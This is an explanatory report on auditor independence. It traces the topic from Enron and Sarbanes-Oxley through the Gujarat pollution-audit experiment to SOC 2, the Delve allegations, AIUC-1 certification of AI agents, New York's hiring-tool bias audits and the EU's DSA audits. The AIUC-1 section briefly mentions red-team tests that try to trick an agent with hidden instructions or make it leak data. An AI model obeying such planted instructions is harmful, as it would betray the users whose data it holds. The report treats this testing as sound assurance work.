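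The most damaging deals involved four entities called the Raptors, which a U.S. Senate subcommittee described in July 2002. The Raptors promised to cover losses on Enron's falling investments, so Enron left those losses out of its profits. But the Raptors had almost nothing to pay with except claims on Enron's own shares, which meant Enron was insuring itself. A partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had put $30 million into each Raptor and received about $40 million back within six months. Enron used the Raptors to hide almost $1 billion of losses in one year.

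Andersen had agreed to this accounting and helped Enron prop up the Raptors when they ran short. Some of its staff objected, including Carl Bass, an expert in the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions. Bass opposed parts of the Raptor accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained. By September Andersen had changed its mind about the accounting. Enron then closed the Raptors, recorded a loss of about $710 million and cut its reported equity by $1.2 billion.

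Andersen's partners discussed dropping Enron as a client in February 2001. According to Fox News (2015), they decided to keep it, estimating that the fees could reach $100 million a year and that they could manage the risks. The magazine CFO later mistakenly described the $100 million as consulting fees that Andersen was already receiving, which would be nearly four times the true figure. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that such fees had made the firm less vigilant.

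Enron's $52 million in fees was little more than half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without Enron. The lead partner on the audit, David Duncan, had much more to lose, because Enron was his main client. The effect of the consulting is harder to judge, since the $25 million audit fee was already a strong reason to keep Enron happy. The Congressional Research Service (2002) still treated the effect of the consulting on Andersen's independence as an open question that summer. By then a jury had convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but the firm had already collapsed.

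The SEC had tried to deal with the conflict before Enron failed. In 2000 its chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed barring firms from selling both audits and consulting to the same client. Members of Congress threatened the SEC's funding, and that November the SEC adopted a weaker rule, which restricted some services and made companies disclose what they paid their auditors. Cray writes in *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?* that the proposal "went nowhere", which is slightly too strong. Without the weaker rule, investors might not have known what Enron was paying Andersen.

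### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules

The U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, changing the relationship between listed companies and their auditors. According to FindLaw, the rules the SEC adopted in January 2003 lengthened the list of services auditors can't provide to the companies they audit and made audit partners rotate more often.

An audit firm may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, run its internal audit, or act as its manager, lawyer or investment banker. Most of these bans are meant to keep the firm from auditing its own work. The firm may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts and the audit, approves it in advance.

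The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave it after five years, and under the SEC's rules they must stay away for another five. The firm itself can stay indefinitely. If an audit manager takes a senior job with the client, such as finance chief, before a one-year cooling-off period has passed, the firm cannot do the next audit. This rule would not have affected Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had come from Andersen in 1991.

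The Act also took the hiring of auditors away from managers. The audit committee now appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. Enron's audit committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but one of its members, Lord Wakeham, received $72,000 from Enron for consulting in 2000, on top of his pay as a director. The Act bars audit committee members from taking such fees.

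### Do consulting fees lead to bad audits?

Once companies had to disclose the fees, researchers could check whether auditors who sold more consulting did worse audits. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) looked at companies in financial trouble, whose auditors may have to warn that the company could fail. Managers dislike these warnings, so an auditor who wanted to protect its consulting income would be expected to give fewer of them. DeFond and his colleagues found no significant link between consulting fees and the chance of a warning.

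Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found a link between consulting fees and signs that managers were manipulating profits. But Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) found that the link depended heavily on how researchers measured the manipulation and the fees.

William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) used a more direct sign of failure, whether a company later had to correct its accounts. They found no clear link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for designing computer systems or for internal audit, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors made fewer corrections, perhaps because the tax staff learned things that helped the audit. Companies that paid their auditors more for a mixed group of other services made more corrections.

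This is fairly good evidence that consulting did not ruin audits in general. It is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because a few firms could give in to a few very large clients without changing the averages much. The comparisons also cannot detect pressures that affect every audit, including any pressure from being paid by the client, because every company in these studies paid its auditor.

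### Why companies pay their own auditors

A company that pays its auditor can replace one it finds too strict. An auditor who knows this may let a doubtful figure pass, and a firm with a reputation for leniency may attract more clients. Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that people who depend on a client also come to see ambiguous evidence the client's way without noticing. If so, telling auditors to be objective will not help much.

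Companies still pay their own auditors partly because it is convenient. The company has the money and the records, and its shareholders bear the cost anyway. If investors had to buy the audit, each would prefer to let the others pay, since anyone can read a published opinion. Liability and the fear of scandal also give auditors some reason to resist their clients.

Politicians have also had chances to change the arrangement and have mostly declined. Congress rejected government auditors in 1933. Wiesen writes that Robert Healy, a government lawyer, suggested a milder reform the next year, in which accountants would report to shareholders instead of directors. The committee's chairman replied that they had "enough to deal with now".

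### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the audited party no longer chooses or pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the regulator.

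Under the system's rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

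The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
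- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeated readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. Auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked too good.

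Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The difference also suggests that whatever bias these auditors had, conscious or not, responded to incentives.

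About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules raise the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

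The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For plants only slightly over the limit, fewer than 10% of responses were that severe. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

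### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment shows that the new rules worked as a whole, but not how much each one contributed. Every plant under them got random assignment, central payment and repeated readings together, and there were too few plants to test each rule separately.

Duflo and colleagues think each part of the reform depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor would get more work. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and invent the numbers as before. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor would struggle to do the job. The extra work cost auditors about 26,000 rupees per plant and they received only about 21,000 more, so the higher fee was not simply a reward for honesty.

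The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. But every plant under the new rules got the bonus at the same time, so this estimate assumes that nothing else changed their auditors' reports at that time. Weaker evidence suggests that repeated readings also mattered by themselves. Auditors at plants under the old rules became more accurate after one of their plants had been checked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

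The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the readings might start colluding with auditors. A smoke reading is also easier to check than a judgment about a company's accounts. Two accountants could honestly disagree about a loan's value, so it would be hard to pay financial auditors for accuracy in the same way.

### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

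The main alternatives change who chooses the auditor, who pays, or how long the auditor stays.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of audit firms | The company | The company | The auditor still wants to please the client until its last term |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, or a lottery | The company, at a set fee | The fee may be too low for good work |
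| Payment by an insurer | The insurer | The insurer, from the company's premiums | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
| Public funding | A public body | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | Politicians can cut the budget |

Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2002, but Congress only ordered a study. The European Union has required rotation since 2016 for listed companies, banks and insurers, usually after ten years, though countries can allow longer. Rotation costs money because a new firm has to learn the client's business, and the firm is more likely to miss things while it learns.

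Italy required rotation much earlier, after at most three terms of three years each. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta (2016) found that Italian auditors were more cautious in their last term, when they could not be reappointed. This suggests that the hope of keeping a client makes auditors more lenient, and that rotation leaves this problem in place for the first six years. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings even though plants there could already keep an auditor for only three years. A company can also get around rotation. The Italian dairy company Parmalat changed its main auditor in 1999 as the law required, but the old firm went on auditing some subsidiaries, including the one at the centre of Parmalat's huge fraud.

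When a regulator assigns auditors, clients can't choose their own. Gujarat adopted this approach across the state in 2015, using software to pick auditors at random, at a fixed cost to plants, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The research funder 3ie notes that the new scheme cited the experiment. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

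In financial auditing, South Korea lets many listed companies choose their auditor for six years, then the regulator assigns one for three. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year, because they need time to learn a client's books. In 2013, a national body was already choosing auditors for English local councils, though Duflo and colleagues wrote that year that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor. A successor body now chooses auditors for nearly all the councils and sets the fees. Appointing auditors this way has not guaranteed good service. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished only about 1% of that year's council audits, partly because fees had been low and there were too few qualified auditors.

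The accounting professor Joshua Ronen has proposed that companies buy insurance to compensate shareholders for losses from false accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor, and would want an honest one because it would have to pay for errors. The company would publish its premium, so investors could see how risky the insurer thought the accounts were. No country has adopted this for company audits. If the policy covered only a small part of the possible losses, the insurer might prefer a cheap audit to a careful one.

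Public funding could come from taxes or a levy. The United States already charges listed companies for the PCAOB in proportion to their market value, so a company worth 1% of the total pays about 1% of the companies' share. A levy for audits could work the same way, but a large company with simple accounts would subsidize the audits of smaller companies with messy ones.

Brundage and colleagues consider several of these options for auditors of AI companies, along with payment by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend a single arrangement because there is so little evidence. Even an outside evaluator that the developer doesn't pay may soften a report, because it needs the developer's cooperation to get access to the next model.

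## How did assurance spread from accounts to security, sustainability and AI products?

A hospital that keeps its patient records with a cloud provider needs to know whether they are safe, but it can't easily inspect the provider's computers itself. Since 2011, American accountants have sold a standard report called SOC 2 for this purpose. They examine the provider's controls, and its customers read the report. The provider chooses and pays the accountant, as a company does with its financial auditor. Accountants have also applied their methods to companies' environmental claims and, in competition with other firms, to AI products.

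### SOC 2

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A control might be a rule that employees lose access to customer data on the day they leave. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, wrote the criteria for judging controls. The criteria always cover security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its data processing. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also says whether they worked over a period of months, and lists the tests and results. Only licensed CPA firms can issue these reports, according to Mondaq's *SOC 2 isn't a software feature, it's an independent attestation*.

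A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, which can be unfavorable. It is not a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Suppose the accountant checks 25 people who left a service provider and finds that four could still log in months later. A hospital that reads the report can decide how much this matters, which it could not do from a badge on the provider's website. SOC 2 examinations also never use the term "compliance", according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy.

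Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect the evidence. These can improve an examination, because the accountant can pull records straight from the client's systems instead of accepting screenshots. But some vendors promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours, and some send clients to accounting firms in their own networks. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, a firm that specialises in security assessments, told the Journal of Accountancy that the resulting reports can be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with the firms he criticised, though the AICPA later warned its reviewers about the same problem.

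Vendors can also put pressure on the accountant. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes arrangements in which the vendor sells the examination as part of a package, sets the accountant's fee and fixes the deadline. Some contracts make the accountant pay the vendor for access to evidence. A strict auditor risks losing one client in a financial audit, but an accountant who depends on a vendor for referrals could lose most of their clients at once.

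### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 an anonymous author who worked for one of its clients accused it of fraud in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The author alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of clients over six months had gone through two audit firms. DeepDelver also alleged that the platform offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened.

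According to The American Bazaar, Delve first replied that it was an "automation platform" that did not issue reports, and that customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with out-of-context screenshots. He also wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. The company was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

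Both sides agree that Delve supplied ready-made minutes and risk assessments. Delve says they were only starting points, while DeepDelver says clients could accept them as finished evidence with a click. The public statements do not settle the more serious question of who wrote the auditors' conclusions. Offering free audits and halting the automation are consistent with the allegation, but a company might have done both just to calm its customers.

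The AICPA said in a notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed "compliance vendor". It promised to act against members who had not followed professional standards or had not enrolled in peer review, and to help regulators deal with unlicensed firms. The notice contains no finding against anyone. The AICPA can discipline its own members but not a software vendor.

DeepDelver's account of buying the service suggests why a poor examination can sell. Delve first asked for $15,000, but dropped to $6,000 when the client seemed ready to go elsewhere. It also included a second security standard and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. DeepDelver admits that the client then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. A start-up like this needs the report to close a sale, and a careful examination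 would cost more and might find problems. The start-up's customers would benefit from more care, but they don't pay for the examination. Polluting plants in Gujarat had a similar reason to pay their auditors less than it cost to take honest measurements.

The AICPA has responded by tightening peer review. In May 2026 it told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, the reviewer may compare about five examinations led by different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across different clients indicate that the firm is not following the standards. This comparison should catch templated work that looks fine in a single report. But these reviews still happen only every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review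 Summary* (2025), and PCAOB inspections do not cover SOC 2 work.

### ISSA 5000

Many companies publish claims about their emissions, working conditions and suppliers, and investors want someone to check them. According to the IAASB's *Proposed ISSA 5000*, the board consulted on an international standard for these checks in August 2023 and published the final version, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. The standard applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though practitioners can use it earlier.

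People who are not accountants, such as environmental engineers, can use ISSA 5000. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) calls the standard "profession agnostic", but practitioners must follow the accountants' international ethics code, including its independence rules, and their firm must apply the international standard on quality management. Practitioners and firms can follow other rules instead if an appropriate authority has decided that these are at least as demanding. Each country decides who may provide sustainability assurance and whether companies must obtain it.

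This leaves open who judges whether an engineering firm's rules are demanding enough. New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, reported that the IAASB expected to sign an agreement on this with the International Accreditation Forum, an association of bodies that accredit certifiers.

The IAASB does not call this work an audit, a term it ordinarily keeps for financial statements and other historical financial information. Most countries that require sustainability assurance, or plan to, are starting with limited assurance. The standard, published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants as *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), requires even limited assurance to be "meaningful". This is a modest requirement, since the assurance need only raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

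According to *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accountancy institute, ICPAK, the standard covers numbers, written descriptions and claims about the future. Suppose a cement maker reports that it emitted 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year, that its board reviews climate risks every quarter, and that it will cut emissions by 40% by 2035. The practitioner can check the tonnage against fuel records and the board's reviews against its minutes. No such records exist for the 2035 target, but the practitioner can still check whether the company calculated it by its stated method, whether the assumptions are supported, and whether the company disclosed that the plan needs equipment nobody has built yet.

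The XRB notes that the final standard makes it clearer in reports that the practitioner is not giving assurance on whether such predictions come true. The cement maker could miss its target badly and the assurance report could still be correct. A similar report on an AI developer's claim that its model will be safe in hospitals would cover the reasons behind the claim, not the model's future behaviour.

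ISSA 5000 keeps the IAASB's rule that criteria must be suitable. Criteria set by law or by a recognised body with an open process are normally presumed to be suitable. A company can also develop its own criteria, but the practitioner must then judge whether they are suitable.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its work on AI. ISO and IEC, the two international standards organisations that published *Conformity assessment*, also published this standard. A company can get a certificate for meeting it. To do so, it hires a certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records.

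If a company sells software for sorting job applications, the auditor would ask whether the company has assessed how the software might harm applicants, who is responsible for fixing problems, and whether the company carried out the tests it had planned. The auditor would not run 1,000 applications through the software to see whether it favours men, and the standard sets no limit on how biased the software can be. A certified company is more likely to notice a fault in its software than one with no procedures, but the certificate does not show that the software is good.

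ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. They already had to follow general rules for certifying management systems, and the new standard adds rules for AI, including what their auditors need to know about it. An accreditation body, usually a national one, can examine the certifier against these rules. But the accreditation body checks only the certifier, the certifier checks the company's procedures, and the company still tests its own AI.

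### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also insures agents, developed it with partners including the law firm Orrick and the research organisation MITRE. According to KPMG (2026), the consortium behind it includes more than 250 security executives from large companies.

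AIUC-1 includes tests of the product itself. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps close them. Then it tests the agent, for example by trying to trick it with hidden instructions or make it leak data. Finally, an authorised assessor such as Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent and the company's safeguards meet the standard. The tests cover the agent as the company deployed it, so a pass does not carry over to other products built on the same language model.

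KPMG's American firm obtained a certificate in August 2026 for one of its own agents, after more than 900 tests. It did not announce a pass rate. Even if an agent passed 900 tests drawn at random from its ordinary work, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 33 in 10,000 tasks (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). AIUC's tests are deliberately hard, so passing them may be stronger evidence than this, but real attackers will try things that the testers did not.

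AIUC helps clients meet its standard and then tests whether they have met it. This would be a self-review threat under the accountants' ethics code. A separate assessor helps, but the assessor relies partly on AIUC's tests. Selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, since it may have to pay if a certified agent causes damage. That reason is stronger the more of the damage its policies cover.

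Companies can combine AIUC-1 with SOC 2 in a format known as SOC 2+, in which accountants add outside criteria to a SOC 2 examination. The SOC 2 criteria might cover who can access the customer data that an AI agent uses, while the AIUC-1 criteria would cover whether the agent invents answers or misuses its tools. A CPA firm that gave an opinion on both would be responsible for its conclusion on the AIUC-1 criteria, even if AIUC ran the tests.

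| Scheme | Who wrote the criteria | Who examines | Who checks the examiner | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The AICPA | A CPA firm | State licensing boards and peer reviewers | The company's controls, not a model |
| ISSA 5000 | Lawmakers, a reporting body or the company; the IAASB wrote the rules for the examiner | An accountant or another qualified practitioner | Varies by country | Published sustainability information |
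| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | A certification body | An accreditation body | The company's processes, not a model |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC and its partners | AIUC runs the tests and an assessor decides | AIUC authorises assessors | The agent and the company's safeguards |

### Are accountants the right people to examine AI?

Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that CPAs are "really well positioned" for this work. The AICPA publishes the magazine and represents the accountants who would be paid for the work. Kostelec cites accountants' credibility and standards that have gone through due process. Those are real advantages over an examiner with no professional oversight. But SOC 2 examiners had the same licences and standards, and the AICPA still had to warn reviewers about copied work. A licence also doesn't show that an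 accountant can find faults in a model. Richard Jackson of EY, a large accounting firm, expects accountants to work alongside technology specialists.

Other firms also have an interest in the answer. Schellman calls its findings objective because it assesses and does not advise, but on a page that ends by inviting readers to contact its team, it recommends combining AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001. KPMG is joining the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1 and could gain from the standard's wider use. AIUC's co-founder says certification can lead to "a broader assurance relationship".

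Even people who sell examinations of AI products disagree about what to call them. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which makes audit software, told the Journal of Accountancy that an "AI audit" sounds like an auditor using AI. She prefers "assurance over AI", but the law often regulates the word "assurance", so her company calls its product an "evaluation report". She also says an examination follows a "scope negotiation", in which the AI vendor's view of its own risks helps determine the criteria. A vendor that considers invented answers a minor risk could get a good report that hardly covers them.

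## What happened when laws required audits of algorithms?

New York City and the European Union both required audits of algorithms before algorithm auditing was a recognised profession. The city's law covers software that employers use to sort job applicants, and the EU's covers the largest online platforms and search engines. New York specified the calculation that auditors had to do, while the EU gave its auditors the methods of accountants but left the criteria mostly open.

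### New York's bias audit

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law treats an audit as a kind of evaluation, defining a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor".

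The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an independent auditor to have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. Auditors do not need a licence or any particular training, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay them.

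Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software picks 60 of the men (30%) and 42 of the women (21%) for interviews. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. For women, this gives:

**impact ratio = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70**

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants.

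Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 usually counts as evidence that a hiring method harms a group's chances. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.70, or even 0.20, and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants might still sue under ordinary discrimination law. The auditor does not have to say whether the tool is fair, so the result is a published number rather than an opinion, much like the findings in an accountant's agreed-upon procedures report.

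The calculation is fixed enough for software to do much of the work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool their audit firm built to do this. But Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

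The required calculation can also miss bias in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11. In small groups, one person's score can change the ratio substantially. In one of the city's worked examples, three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, which gave them a ratio of 0.33. If one more had done so, the ratio would have been 0.44.

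### Few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside several other factors can decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

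*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had audits that the researchers could find. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The law requires a new audit every year, but for 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 successors from 2024.

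In the reports that Wright's team collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. The high ratios are weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because an employer that sees a low ratio before publishing has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

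### What the published audits left out

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. Some audits lacked this information for more than half of the applicants.

Suppose software selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, so the ratio for women is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio drops to 0.60. If it instead selected all 50 women, the ratio rises to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% of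 the ratios were below 0.8.

If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead. Some auditors invented applicants and gave them random scores. Random scores favour no group on average, whatever the hiring tool does, so such an audit gives no information about the tool. Auditors can also pool data from several employers. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own data to the pool, but readers often could not tell how much it had contributed. That share matters because employers set different cut-off scores for the same tool.

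Auditors did not always follow the formula either. It compares every group with the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Some vendors and auditors also drew conclusions that the numbers could not support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor marked tools "passed" even when most applicants' sex or race was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

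### Enforcement in New York

An employer that breaks Local Law 144 can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action. The city also had no way to check whether employers' published figures were accurate, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

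The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had also handled complaints badly. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law anyway, because applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

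The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is among the firms that perform the most bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers that the department might enforce the law more strictly. In April, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* still described tougher enforcement as a prediction.

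### The Digital Services Act's audit rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", and Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets dozens of duties, such as handling users' complaints and offering a feed not based on personal profiles. The company must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for breaking the law.

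Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have recently sold the company other services related to the matters it audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) calls the Act's conditions for auditors a "clear invitation" to the Big Four, the world's largest accounting firms.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), and they borrow heavily from accounting:

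- Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit.
- For each duty, they must consider inherent, control and detection risk, the three parts of the accountants' audit risk model.
- They must set a materiality threshold and describe it in their report.
- They must grade the company's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

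The EU had no equivalent of accounting standards to go with these methods. The DSA requires platforms, for example, to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, but does not set a number of days. Under the 2024 rules, auditors base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. Facebook's benchmark for "timely" was 72 hours, according to Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. The law also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook took "frequently" to mean at least seven violations in a year, and its first penalty was a 24-hour block.

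If a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the auditor's conclusion under the rules should be "positive with comments". Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* explains that the Commission, at the request of many audit firms and platforms, removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. American auditors in 1934 could at least compare a company's chosen methods with accepted principles, but auditors in 2024 had no accepted principles for what "timely" meant.

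### What the auditors concluded

Companies published the first audits under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four firms, did 17 of the 19. FTI Consulting audited X (formerly Twitter), and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. Holistic AI was also one of the busiest bias auditors in New York.

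The table shows the results of the first two rounds, from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
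| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

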